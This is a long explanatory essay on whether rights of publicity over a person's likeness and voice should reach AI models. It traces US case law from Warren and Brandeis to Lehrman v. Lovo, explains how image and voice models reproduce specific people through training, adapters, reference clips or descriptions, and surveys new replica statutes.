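# Should rights over likeness and voice reach AI models that can reproduce a person?

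## What the right over likeness and voice protects

The right of publicity is a person's legal right to control certain uses of their name, image, voice or other marks of identity. In the United States it is mainly state law. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) reports that about half the states have adopted it. The paper traces disputes over likeness to 1858, when a French court ordered the seizure of unauthorised drawings of a famous actress on her deathbed. Many other countries protect a person's likeness through privacy law instead. Britain has no general right of this kind, so claimants there rely on older legal claims such as passing off, which covers misrepresentation in trade.

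Generative AI models can now produce digital replicas, which are newly made, computer-generated and highly realistic representations readily identifiable as a particular person's voice or appearance. The U.S. Copyright Office identified gaps in existing law and asked Congress for a federal statute protecting all individuals against the knowing distribution of unauthorised replicas (*Copyright Office Releases Part 1 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2024). Lawmakers could also regulate the photographs and recordings used in training, or the trained model with its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Any of these laws would build on a right that judges and legislators developed mostly in disputes over advertising.

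### From privacy to publicity

In the United States, the right over likeness and voice began with privacy. *The Right to Privacy*, published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1890 by the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, responded to "instantaneous photographs" and a gossiping press. Warren and Brandeis wanted a remedy for private people whose portraits circulated without permission. Courts already stopped strangers from publishing other people's private letters, usually on the ground that the letters were property. Warren and Brandeis argued that property could not be the real reason. If a man's diary mentioned that he and his wife ate dinner apart one evening, a court would forbid a stranger to publish even that fact, although it is no literary work and has no market value. They concluded that the courts were protecting an "inviolate personality", and that the same principle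 should therefore apply to the photographer and the owner of "any other modern device for rewording or reproducing scenes or sounds".

New York's highest court rejected a privacy claim over likeness in *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co.* (1902), in which a young woman had sued over some 25,000 advertising prints of her portrait. The same court still cited *Roberson* in *Lohan v Take-Two Interactive Software, Inc* (2018) when it said that the state's judge-made law had historically given no claim for invasion of privacy. *A Historical Retrospective on New York's Right of Publicity Law* describes a public outcry over the 1902 decision, to which the legislature responded in 1903 by making it a misdemeanour to use a living person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. The statute also let the person sue, and it covered people who were not famous.

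The word "publicity" came fifty years later, from a lawsuit between two chewing-gum companies. Haelan had paid baseball players for the exclusive right to use their photographs in selling gum, and its rival Topps used photographs of some of the same players. Topps argued that a player's only legal interest in his picture was the privacy right, which protected his feelings. Because he could waive that right but not sell it, Topps said, Haelan had bought nothing it could enforce against a competitor. Judge Jerome Frank (1953) rejected the argument in *Haelan Laboratories, Inc. v. Topps Chewing Gum, Inc*. He wrote that a man has, besides his right of privacy, a right in the publicity value of his photograph, and that he can grant that right exclusively to somebody else. Actors and ballplayers do not mind being seen but want to be paid for it, and an advertiser will pay little for a face that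 every other advertiser may use.

*Haelan* is not good law in New York, even though Frank was applying that state's law. New York's highest court later ruled that the state has no judge-made right of publicity, according to *New York* in the Right of Publicity Roadmap, an online guide to state laws. Other states still adopted the idea.

In 1977, the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of Hugo Zacchini, a human cannonball who was shot into a net some 200 feet away at an Ohio county fair. His act lasted about fifteen seconds. He asked a television reporter not to film it, but the reporter returned the next day and filmed the whole act, which the station showed on the evening news. In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting Co.* (1977), a majority of five held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech did not stop Ohio from making the station pay. The majority distinguished Zacchini's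 claim from the privacy wrong of putting someone in a false light, which concerns reputation and distress, and considered it closer to patent or copyright. Zacchini was happy for people to see the act, and the dispute was about "who gets to do the publishing". The majority also stressed that the case was narrow, because the station had broadcast an entire act that Zacchini was normally paid to perform, which is very different from using a name or face in an advertisement. *Zacchini* therefore lends less support to broad claims over likeness than its fame suggests.

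### Imitated voices

The cases closest to AI replicas involve human imitators. In 1985 the agency Young & Rubicam was making television commercials for Ford with popular songs of the seventies and wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want To Dance". Her manager turned the agency down. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years, played her Midler's record and told her to sound as much like it as she could. Many of Hedwig's friends thought it was Midler singing, and so did a manager in the entertainment business who had no connection with Midler.

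California's publicity statute did not help Midler, because it covered only the use of a person's own voice, and the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co*, Judge John Noonan (1988) found the claim in California's judge-made law. He relied on an earlier case in which a tobacco company had used a racing driver's distinctively marked car in a commercial. The driver's features were not visible, but some viewers worked out who he was, and that was enough for a claim. Noonan reasoned that a voice is more personal than a car. He held only that a seller commits a wrong by deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product, and he expressly declined to condemn every imitation in an advertisement.

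Midler needed this rule because copyright could not help her. Copyright protects works "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". A recording is fixed, so its owner can stop others from copying those sounds. A voice is not fixed, because it is a capacity to make sounds, including sounds no one has recorded. According to the congressional notes on the Copyright Act, imitating a recorded performance does not infringe copyright in the recording, however exact the imitation. Ford's agency had licensed the song from its copyright owner and made a new recording with a different singer, so it had not infringed any copyright.

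The same reasoning limits voice claims. Nancy Sinatra sued over a tyre commercial that used "These Boots Are Made For Walkin'" and lost in 1970 because she was in effect claiming the song, which the advertiser had paid to use. Under New York's present statute, set out in the New York State Senate's *Action for injunction and for damages*, the copyright owner of a recording may keep selling and licensing it if the singer's contract conferred that right. A singer may therefore control her voice but be unable to withdraw a recording that the record company owns. A cloned voice singing a song that the singer never recorded raises a claim like Midler's.

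Four years after *Midler*, the same appeals court heard a case with stronger evidence of intent. Tom Waits had often said publicly that musicians should not do commercials. An agency working for Frito-Lay hired Stephen Carter, a Dallas musician who had spent ten years perfecting a Waits imitation, for a Doritos radio advertisement modelled on Waits's song "Step Right Up". The agency's producer grew nervous and asked Carter to tone down the imitation, but nobody liked the result. Frito-Lay could have used a safer version by another singer but chose Carter's, and the advertisement ran on more than 250 stations.

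Judge Boochever (1992), in *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc*, upheld the verdict for Waits and clarified what counts as taking a voice. Anyone is free to copy a singer's style. The trial judge had told the jury that people familiar with Waits's voice had to believe he was the one singing. It was not enough for listeners to be reminded of Waits or to think the singer sounded like him. A good voice clone could routinely meet this test, which is demanding for a human mimic.

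### What a claimant has to prove

A defendant usually infringes the right by using some aspect of the claimant's identity without consent, if the claimant is identifiable from it and, in many states, if the use served a commercial purpose. Creating the likeness by computer is not in itself a defence. In a 2018 suit over a video-game character, the New York Court of Appeals accepted that a computer-generated image can be a "portrait" under the 1903 statute, but the claimant lost because the character was not recognisable as her.

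Beyond these elements, state laws differ widely, as New York and Tennessee show. The comparison below follows the Right of Publicity Roadmap's entries for the two states.

| | New York | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the right | Statute only | Statute, and probably judge-made law too |
| Voice | Since 1995, in civil claims | Since 2024 |
| Purpose of the use | Advertising or trade | Advertising, merchandise or fundraising; since 2024 also knowing, unauthorised publication of a voice or likeness for any purpose |
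| Must the claimant be famous? | No | Probably not |
| After death | 40 years, for "deceased personalities" | Ten years, then possibly for as long as commercial use continues |

In California's voice cases, Midler and Waits could sue over an imitation because their voices were widely known. The Waits jury had to take this to mean known to a large number of people over a relatively large area. Waits did not have to be a superstar, but a wedding singer with a local following would presumably fail, however perfect the copy. California's voice claim also requires deliberate imitation, whereas New York allows ordinary damages without proof that the user knew the use was unlawful, and reserves exemplary damages for knowing violations.

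### Dignity or property

Much of this variety comes from an old disagreement about why the right exists. For Warren and Brandeis, the injury was to the person. On that view, a schoolteacher has as strong a claim as a film star, and only she can enforce it. She can give others permission to use her likeness or voice, but she cannot sell them the claim itself. The right would naturally end, or at least weaken, when she dies. *Haelan* and *Zacchini* base the right on commercial value. Such a right suits people whose identity is worth money. The holder can sell the right, license it and leave it to heirs, and the measure of the injury is the fee the defendant avoided paying.

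In *Zacchini*, the Court added the argument that performers will invest more in their acts if they can collect the rewards. This works well for a human cannonball act that one family had developed over fifty years, but badly for a face, which people have whether or not the law rewards them for it. Warren and Brandeis had already rejected effort as the test for protection, noting that behaving well in business and at home can take more work than painting a picture or writing a book.

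In practice, the law mixes the two theories. The jury awarded Waits $100,000 for the market value of his services, $75,000 for damage to his goodwill and future publicity value, and $200,000 for injury to his peace, happiness and feelings. More than half of the compensation for a supposedly commercial wrong was for personal hurt, and the appeals court upheld it, along with $2 million in punitive damages. Tennessee law calls the right property and makes it freely assignable, yet seems to extend it to people whose identity has no commercial value.

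The choice of theory has practical effects once replicas are cheap to make. If damages depend only on market value, a private person whose voice somebody clones can recover almost nothing in court. If the right is fully transferable, the person copied can lose control of it. A New York court has held that an agent could permanently waive a client's rights over his image, although the client neither knew of the waiver nor agreed to the use. A Tennessee court found a parent's consent to a child's photograph sufficient for advertising decades later, in settings that nobody had discussed with the person pictured. These rulings were tolerable when the consent was to a photograph. Because a replica can be made to say anything, the dignity theory is the better guide to who should have the right, and there is a strong reason to limit how much of it a person can sign away.

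### Using an identity and being able to imitate one

On either theory, the traditional wrong is something that a person does with an identity. Carter had been imitating Waits on stage for ten years before the Doritos advertisement, and Waits sued Frito-Lay and its agency. The court did not have to rule on Carter's own position, but nothing in its reasoning makes his skill at imitation unlawful. It condemned a broadcast that sold corn chips in a voice listeners took to be Waits's. *Zacchini* contains a similar limit. The majority noted that nobody was claiming the power to stop the station from staging its own human cannonball act.

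New York's statute goes further and protects some suppliers. It does not stop anyone from selling or transferring material that contains a person's likeness or voice to a user who will use it lawfully. A photo library can therefore hold a celebrity's picture and supply it to a newspaper, but an advertiser that prints the picture without consent violates the statute.

The focus on use has a sound basis. Bariach and colleagues surveyed the literature on deepfakes and related harms to classify the dangers of generated images. They concluded that most of the harms arise when somebody distributes an image, since the person who generated it knows that it is artificial. But the old rule also relied on convincing human mimics being scarce and able to object, which judges never had to mention. Carter, for example, told the producer that Waits would be unhappy with the commercial. Once a model can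 reproduce a voice, its developer can give that ability to any number of users, and nobody can withdraw it if the weights are public.

That is why lawmakers are looking further up the chain. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, divide the making of AI content into eight stages, from the original creative works through datasets, training and fine-tuning to deployment and the finished output, with different people making choices at each. For likeness and voice, there are three main places where a duty could fall:

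- **The output.** Since July 2024, a person in Tennessee who publishes someone's voice or likeness, knowing that the use is unauthorised, violates that person's right. This is the nearest descendant of *Midler*, without the requirement of an advertisement.
- **The training data.** A law could require a developer to get a singer's permission before training a voice model on her recordings, whether or not anyone ever published an imitation.
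- **The weights.** A duty here would fall on whoever makes or releases a model that can produce the copy. Tennessee comes close to this by imposing liability for knowingly distributing an algorithm, software or other tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's likeness or voice without authorisation. An adapter, a small file of extra weights that makes a larger model sing like one named artist, is the obvious candidate.

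## How a model reproduces a particular person

A system that copies someone usually uses information about that person's face or voice, which may come from the training data, a small extra file, or a recording the user supplies. Sometimes the system has no such information, and the resemblance comes from a general description or chance. A duty on training data can therefore stop only the copies that depend on training data.

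### Scoring a resemblance

Engineers compare faces and voices by turning each into an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length. A network called a speaker encoder does this for voices. Its developers usually train it on recordings labelled by speaker, adjusting it until recordings of one person give similar lists and recordings of different people give dissimilar ones. Tang and Groh (2026) tested six speaker encoders in *VIPBench*, which produce between 192 and 512 numbers per recording. Face encoders work in much the same way. A common one, ArcFace, produces 512 numbers in the version that *NAMESAKES* (2026) uses to test whether image models have memorised named people.

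The standard measure for both voices and faces is cosine similarity:

c = (e₁ · e₂) / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two embeddings. The top of the fraction multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results. The bottom is the product of their lengths, so only their directions affect c. For two tiny embeddings, (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24, the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, and c is 0.96. Embeddings that point the same way score 1, unrelated ones score about 0, and the minimum is −1.

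A model can have a high average similarity score even if many of its generated faces don't closely resemble the person. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) therefore adds a match rate, which depends on how many generated faces reach a chosen similarity threshold. It also compares each face with an anchor built from several photographs of the person, since a single photograph may be unrepresentative.

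These scores have limits that matter if a court or regulator relies on them. Different encoders use different scales, so 0.7 on one test may be a worse match than 0.6 on another. *When Few Steps Are Enough* (2026) acknowledges that ArcFace is an imperfect measure of identity, especially for heavily stylised pictures. The best encoder in Tang and Groh's tests accounted for only 61% of the explainable variation in listeners' judgements.

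A speaker embedding does not identify a person as a fingerprint does. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence and found no support for the idea that everyone has a stable, unique voiceprint. A voice changes with age, mood and speaking style, and embeddings also pick up the recording conditions. Federal law in the United States nonetheless lists a "voice print" as an example of "unique biometric data". A statute that defined a replica by a similarity score would also wrongly treat a voice as a stable, unique identifier.

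### Route 1: learned in training

A general-purpose image model learns from pictures paired with captions. To train a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion, which has open weights, engineers add noise to each picture and adjust the model's weights so that it gets better at removing the noise, using the caption as a guide. When many captions name the same actor, these adjustments link the name to a face. The link is spread across the weights, not stored in a separate file for the actor. A user who types the name gets pictures of the actor in scenes that nobody photographed.

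Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many training pictures a model needs to reproduce a person. They chose 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, some with far more pictures in the training data than others. They then generated 1,000 images of each person with Stable Diffusion and measured how closely the faces matched the training pictures. They did not use the more direct test, training a series of models on more and more pictures of one person, because they estimated it would cost about $10 million for somebody much photographed.

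People with few training pictures scored close to 0. Scores jumped somewhere between 234 and 527 pictures, depending on the model and the group, and the highest reached about 0.5. Fifteen raters also judged a sample of the images for resemblance, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with the scores.

Those figures would make a poor legal threshold, because they describe older models and come from comparing different people rather than from adding pictures of the same person. There were also exceptions. The actress Thandiwe Newton had only 172 pictures under that name but scored far above others with similar counts. Another 12,177 pictures carried the name Thandie Newton. Cacee Cobb had 706 pictures but a low score, probably because she was alone in only six of them.

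Removing someone's pictures before training should prevent most copies made this way, if the developer catches every name the person goes by. It doesn't change models already in use, for which a developer would have to try unlearning.

A speech model could in principle learn the voice of a broadcaster who has been recorded often in the same way, if its training transcripts named the broadcaster. But with current voice-cloning models, users usually supply a recording of the voice they want to reproduce.

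### Route 2: an adapter

Most people have too few captioned pictures online for a general-purpose model to learn their faces. But anyone with a handful of photographs of a person can teach the model that person's face through further training, called fine-tuning. DreamBooth, a Google technique that Bariach and colleagues describe, lets a user add a person or object to an existing image model from a few pictures. *No Way To Steal My Face* (2026), a study of defences against this kind of copying, used DreamBooth with four photographs of each person. Fine-tuning takes far fewer pictures than the hundreds needed in Verma and colleagues' study because it concentrates on one face and starts from a model that can already draw faces in general.

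In its original form DreamBooth changes the model's own weights, which leaves the user with another very large file. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this. Much of a model consists of large tables of weights, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W untouched and adds a correction made from two thin matrices, B and A:

W' = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, while A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each contains 65,536 weights, so together they add 131,072, about 0.8% of the number in W. Their product, BA, has the same dimensions as W, so it can still adjust every weight in W.

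This saving makes the correction less flexible. When a list of 4,096 numbers passes through the correction, A reduces it to 16 numbers and B expands those back to 4,096. The correction can therefore respond to only 16 features of its input, which is usually enough for one face or voice because the model still uses its original weights for everything else.

To make an adapter of a singer, a user collects pictures or recordings of her and, for an image model, pairs the pictures with a chosen word. The adapter's matrix B normally starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. Training then adjusts only A and B until the model reproduces the singer. A real model has many matrices, and the adapter holds an A and a B for each one the user chose to modify.

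Voice models accept the same kind of file. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes adapters for 14 accents, made for a speech model with 886 million weights. Each adapter has 8.9 million weights, about 1% of the model, and would take up about 18 megabytes at two bytes per weight. The user can also turn an adapter up or down by multiplying BA by a number. At full strength, these adapters raised the share of clips with the intended accent from about 13% to 39%, but also raised the rate of misspoken words from under 4% to 14%. Adapters of individual people may behave differently, but the example shows that an adapter can strengthen one trait while lowering general quality.

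The adapter now contains the information about the singer. People can copy, share or sell it separately from the base model, but it produces nothing without that model. A user can also calculate W' once and save the result, which merges the adapter into a set of weights that looks ordinary. Removing the singer from the original training data would not prevent this, since the user supplies the pictures or recordings afterwards.

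### Route 3: a reference clip or photograph

Reference conditioning needs no training on the person. In Clark and colleagues' model, ZONOS3-Mini, the user supplies a recording and a text. A speaker encoder reduces the recording to 192 numbers, which take up 768 bytes at four bytes each. A small conversion layer turns these numbers into the format that the speech model uses internally. The speech model receives the converted numbers alongside the text and generates speech in a voice that fits those numbers. The weights stay the same, and the next user can supply a different voice.

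Other systems keep more of the recording. VoxCPM2 compresses the clip and places all of it before the text, between start and end markers, so everything the model generates afterwards can draw on it (*VoxCPM2 Technical Report*, 2026). ZONOS3-Mini can also use the full clip, which carries intonation and background conditions as well as the speaker's identity. The short summary nevertheless gave closer clones, with an average similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.70 for the full clip.

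Image models use photographs in a similar way. *AnyPhoto* (2026) describes a model trained to put given faces into new scenes. Part of the error that training aimed to reduce was the difference between the reference face and the generated one, as measured by the face-recognition model ArcFace. The model tended to paste in the reference photograph unchanged, so the reference was often swapped for another photograph of the same person. This pushed the model towards features that stay constant between pictures.

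IP-Adapter, an older tool in this group, is a set of extra weights, but the same set works for any face a user supplies. Its name is confusing because "adapter" can also mean a set of weights made to reproduce a particular person. A law against "adapters" would need to distinguish between these two kinds.

During training, these models learn the general skill of matching a voice or face to a reference. ZONOS3-Mini's developers trained it on 6.1 million hours of speech, repeatedly pairing one clip of a speaker with another clip of the same speaker. Removing one person from the training data would leave the skill intact. The model cloned voices from test recordings that were not in its training data, although other recordings of some of those speakers may have been. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) provide stronger evidence in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*.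 They recruited 220 ordinary people online, recorded them and cloned each person's voice from two recordings with a commercial service, ElevenLabs. It is very unlikely that the service had trained on these particular people.

### Route 4: a description or chance

VoxCPM2 can also create a voice without a recording, from a written description such as "an elderly woman with a rough voice and a certain accent". The user puts the description before the text to be spoken. ZONOS3-Mini lets users change the apparent age, gender or texture of a voice by shifting its embedding.

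An invented voice may still sound like a real person. Tang and Groh paired recordings of different public figures of the same gender, broad age group and speech community, and in 26% of answers listeners said they were hearing one person. If listeners confuse real people this easily, they will sometimes mistake an invented voice for a real person's too. A user could also seek a resemblance deliberately by generating a hundred voices from a description of a singer and keeping the closest.

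There may be no sharp line between an invented voice and a copied one. Tang and Groh made 8,100 blends of two cloned voices, varying one speaker's weight from zero to full. The share of listeners who heard the reference speaker in a blend ranged from none to all, with every level of agreement in between. A law that protects "readily identifiable" people has to set a cutoff somewhere in that range.

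When the resemblance is a coincidence, the system holds no information specific to that person, and removing their recordings from the training data would not help. Coincidence is hard to prove, however. A developer may say that a voice arose by chance when the model learned it in training, and the output alone often does not show which happened.

### How good the copies are

A model can reproduce a person's voice from a few seconds of speech. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), on systems that generate video with sound, reports that similarity to the speaker's voice rises as the clip lengthens from about one second and levels off at four seconds. For *Alania-2* (2026), a Turkish system tested on four speakers, longer clips helped more, and the similarity score rose from 0.56 with five seconds to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to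 30 seconds. Clips longer than that made the speech break down. Using more clips can also help a little. In *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (2026), similarity rose from 0.605 with one clip to 0.633 with three.

Models with open weights now match closed ones on similarity to a speaker's voice. Seed-TTS-eval, a widely used test, has 1,088 English and 2,020 Chinese samples, according to *Confucius4-TTS* (2026). In a comparison that VoxCPM2's developers published in June 2026, the best open model, LongCat-Audio-DiT, scored 0.786 in English and 0.818 in Chinese, while the best closed scores were 0.771 and 0.797. In November, Clark and colleagues compared ZONOS3-Mini with commercial services in four languages. On clean recordings, it scored 0.831, compared with 0.850 for Cartesia's Sonic 3.6 and 0.829 for ElevenLabs v4.

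High scores of this kind need some scepticism. Across all 55 test sets, Clark and colleagues' clones averaged 0.812, while a second genuine recording of the same speakers averaged 0.738. This doesn't mean the clones sounded more like the speakers than the speakers' own recordings did. The developers had tuned the model partly on the same similarity measure used to test it. An earlier version of the model also scored higher against the clip it was copying (0.58) than against another recording of the same person (0.52), so it was probably copying some features of the recording as well as the voice.

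Listeners' judgments are the better test, since the law depends on whom people recognise. Barrington and colleagues played pairs of recordings to 304 people and asked whether the speaker was the same. Tang and Groh asked 1,290 people the same question about 100 celebrities, whose voices they had cloned with an earlier Cartesia model. The table shows how often listeners answered "same".

| Pair of recordings | Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | Tang and Groh (all answers) |
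|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 11% | 26% |

The studies differ mainly in how well listeners recognised genuine speakers. Tang and Groh's listeners probably had a harder task because the recordings came from separate interviews and podcasts, where the same person can sound different. Even so, in both studies listeners' judgements placed a clone roughly four-fifths of the way from a stranger's voice to another real recording of the same person. Many clones, though not all, would probably pass the *Waits* test, which depends on what listeners actually believe. About a quarter of Tang and Groh's clones sounded like somebody else to most listeners.

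How real a voice sounds is a separate question from whose voice it is. Barrington and colleagues found that people correctly identified clones as AI-generated 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) cloned the voices of 40 people from about four minutes of speech each, then removed breaths and obvious faults from both the real and cloned recordings. In their final experiment, listeners judged 70% of the clones and 72% of the real voices to be human. Voices that the same company's software had generated without copying a specific person passed as human only 39% of the time.

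Knowing a speaker does not reliably protect people from being fooled by a clone of that speaker's voice. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites a study in which people who knew a professor correctly identified a clone of the professor's voice in only 37% of cases. It also reports that many studies find accuracy between 60% and 80%, and that the choice of cloning method alone can shift the average by up to 20%.

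The evidence on faces is thinner. *MYSTIQUE* (2026) tests methods for transferring one person's face to another person's performance. One method, Face-Adapter, averaged a score of 0.501 on its 240 targets. The benchmark's builders treated photographs as linked if their average score was 0.30 or higher. Earlier studies that Barrington and colleagues summarise found that viewers did no better than chance at telling real portraits from AI-generated ones. For video with sound, accuracy ranged from slightly better than chance to 80% or more for political speeches. Those studies tested whether viewers could tell if the person on screen was real, so they do not show how often viewers would recognise a particular individual.

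### Open weights and the four test cases

Anyone can download several of these models. Clark and colleagues released ZONOS3-Mini's weights and training code, and the model generates speech in real time on a Pixel 9 phone. VoxCPM2's weights are public, under a permissive licence, and it runs on a consumer graphics card. Its developers' comparison also lists LongCat-Audio-DiT, OmniVoice, Qwen3-TTS, MOSS-TTS and the smaller version of CosyVoice 3 as open. Among image generators, Stable Diffusion has open weights, as do the two FLUX.1 models that *When Few Steps Are Enough* used for identity-preserving pictures. ElevenLabs and Cartesia keep their models on their own servers.

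A single downloaded model can offer several routes to reproducing a person. VoxCPM2 can clone a voice from a clip or create one from a description, and its developers also published the code for fine-tuning it. A law that restricts one route may therefore leave the model's users with others. The four routes give the following test cases for any rule on likeness.

| Route and test case | What goes in | Where the information about the person is | What comes out | Would removal from the training data prevent the copy? |
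|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Learned in training:** a user names a film star | Hundreds or more captioned pictures during training, then a name | Across the weights of the general-purpose model | New pictures of the star | Mostly, if the developer catches every name, and only in models trained afterwards |
| **2. Adapter:** a user trains a file on one singer | A few pictures or recordings | In the adapter, or in the altered weights if the user merges the two | Any number of new pictures or recordings of the singer | No |
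| **3. Reference conditioning:** a user clones a private person | A short clip or a photograph | In the clip or photograph and its embedding | New speech or pictures of that person | No |
| **4. Description or chance:** an invented voice resembles an actor | A written description, or nothing about the actor | Nowhere in particular, unless the model learned the actor in training | A voice that some listeners take for the actor's | No, if the resemblance is a coincidence |

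## Liability for publishing a replica

A rule on publication can treat all four test cases alike, because it depends on whether people recognise the person and whether that person agreed, not on how someone made the copy. Older law already provides some of this protection, as two New York voice actors found when a company began selling clones of their voices.

### Lehrman v. Lovo

In May 2020 an anonymous user of Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work, hired the voice actor Paul Lehrman to record some scripts for $1,200. At Lehrman's request, the client guaranteed to use the recordings only for a research project. Linnea Sage had taken similar work for $400 in October 2019, after her client told her that the scripts were tests for radio advertisements and would stay inside the company.

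According to the actors, both clients worked for Lovo, which sold computer-generated narration by subscription. In July 2023 the actors listened to a podcast with a narrator who sounded just like Lehrman. They discovered that Lovo was offering a clone of his voice under the name "Kyle Snow" and a clone of Sage's as "Sally Coleman". Kyle Snow was apparently the software's default voice. Lovo had also played one of Sage's real recordings next to her clone in a pitch to investors, which it had posted on YouTube. When the actors' lawyers complained, Lovo answered that it had permission, that the voices sold badly and that it had removed them anyway. The actors say both voices stayed available.

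The plaintiffs sued Lovo in May 2024. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025), Judge J. Paul Oetken decided which of their claims could go ahead. He had to assume at that stage that their account was true, so he made no finding about what Lovo had done.

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| New York's publicity statute | Went ahead | It covers a clone of a living person's voice |
| Breach of contract | Went ahead | The Fiverr messages could amount to a binding promise |
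| New York consumer protection law | Went ahead | Lovo offered subscribers commercial rights that it could not give |
| Copyright, for Sage's real recording in the pitch | Went ahead | Lovo reproduced the actual sounds |
| Copyright, for training on the recordings | Failed, with permission to try again | The complaint did not explain what training involves |
| Copyright, for the cloned speech | Failed | Imitating recorded sounds does not infringe |
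| Federal trademark law | Failed | The voices were the actors' product, not a sign of who made it |
| Fraud, unjust enrichment and similar claims | Failed | They mostly repeated the contract or publicity claims |

Lovo's main defence to the publicity claim was that New York's older statute did not cover digital replicas of living people, because the state had added a rule in 2021 on replicas of dead people. Oetken disagreed. The 2018 video-game ruling had already brought computer-generated images under the older statute, so lawmakers had no need to mention the living. He thought "voice" was, if anything, a broader word than "picture", since it does not refer to a particular medium. The invented names did not help Lovo either, because otherwise anyone could take a voice and escape liability by renaming it.

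Timing was a harder problem for the actors. New York allows one year to bring a publicity claim, normally counted from the first publication, and Lovo had published the clones well over a year before they sued. But the year starts again if somebody republishes the material, and Oetken thought this exception could apply because the software keeps producing new clips. If other courts agree, a company that sells a clone can be sued for as long as customers can use it.

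Lovo had promised subscribers full commercial rights in what they generated, but Oetken considered the promise misleading because subscribers could face publicity claims themselves. A business that bought narration for an advertisement may therefore be as liable as the company that supplied the voice.

The federal claims failed for reasons that would defeat the same claims in most voice clone cases. The rule that left Bette Midler without a copyright claim over a human imitation of her voice applies equally to imitation by software. Oetken left open only the unlikely case of a clone that exactly recreates an existing recording.

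Oetken considered how the actors' trademark theory would apply to a new voice actor who happens to sound like Lehrman. Because trademark infringement requires no intent, Lehrman could sue the newcomer for speaking in his natural voice. Oetken was also wary of trademark rights because people can sell them. He described how a society that held Jacques Cousteau's rights successfully sued the explorer's granddaughter for using his name and likeness in her business.

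The training claim failed because the actors had pleaded only that Lovo used their voices "to train Genny", its software. Without even a general account of the training, Oetken could not tell which of their exclusive rights Lovo might have infringed, though he thought they could easily fix this. He did not decide whether the training was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. But he accepted that Lovo plausibly had no licence for it, since building a commercial model is neither academic research nor a test of radio scripts.

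The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI lawsuits. Lovo moved to dismiss the training claim again in September (*Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, 2025), and the judge had apparently not ruled when the company filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy on 27 May 2026 (*Notice of Bankruptcy*, 2026). In Chapter 7, a trustee sells the company's assets and divides the money among its creditors, and the filing normally halts lawsuits against the company. The actors may therefore collect very little, even though their central claim survived.

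### Statutes written for replicas

New York's old statute applies only to advertising and trade, and courts do not extend it to news or matters of public interest. The statute was enough to reach Lovo, which was selling the voices and did not raise a free speech defence. A replica in a film or a song is a harder case, and several legislatures have written new rules to cover such replicas or fill other gaps.

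| Law | Whom it protects | What it prohibits or requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1836 | Dead people whose identity had commercial value, for 70 years | Producing or distributing a replica in an audiovisual work or sound recording without the estate's consent | In force since January 2025 |
| Illinois HB 4875 | Individuals, living or dead | Distributing a recording or audiovisual work while knowing that it contains an unauthorised replica | In force since January 2025 |
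| New York's rule on deceased performers | Dead performers, for 40 years | Using a replica in scripted works or musical performances without consent | In force since 2021, strengthened in December 2025 |
| New York's rule on synthetic performers | Audiences | Advertisers must disclose AI-generated performers who are not recognisable as anyone real | In force since June 2026 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (federal) | Identifiable people in intimate images | Knowingly publishing such images without consent, including realistic fakes | Signed in May 2025; removal duty since May 2026 |
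| Danish copyright amendment | Everyone, until 50 years after death | Making a realistic digital imitation available to the public without consent | Government proposal of 2025, with a planned start of 31 March 2026 |

In California, a dead film star's estate can recover at least $10,000 for an unauthorised replica in a new film, while a living actor has to rely on the state's older publicity law. There is some logic to this, since a living actor can object, negotiate and turn to a union, and California passed a separate law in 2024 against vague contracts for replicas. Illinois protects living people as well, but the claimant has to show that the distributor knew what the work contained.

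New York's law on synthetic performers applies only when nobody can recognise a real person in the performer. It gives no one control over a likeness, and it would not have helped Lehrman or Sage.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only intimate images. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements, and a person who publishes an intimate image of an adult can go to prison for up to two years. The Act does not cover voices, and it gives the person pictured no new right to sue.

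Denmark's proposal is closest to a general right. An ordinary Dane could demand removal of a replica without having to show that they are famous, that the replica appeared in an advertisement, or that they lost income. The government put the proposal in copyright law, although a face is not a creative work, and included exceptions for parody and satire.

### The NO FAKES Act

The US Copyright Office supported a similar federal right in its July 2024 report. The Office did not want anyone to be liable merely for making a replica. Under its proposal, people could license their likeness but not sell the right outright. To protect free speech, the Office preferred that courts weigh the interests in each case, because a fixed list of exceptions might be too rigid.

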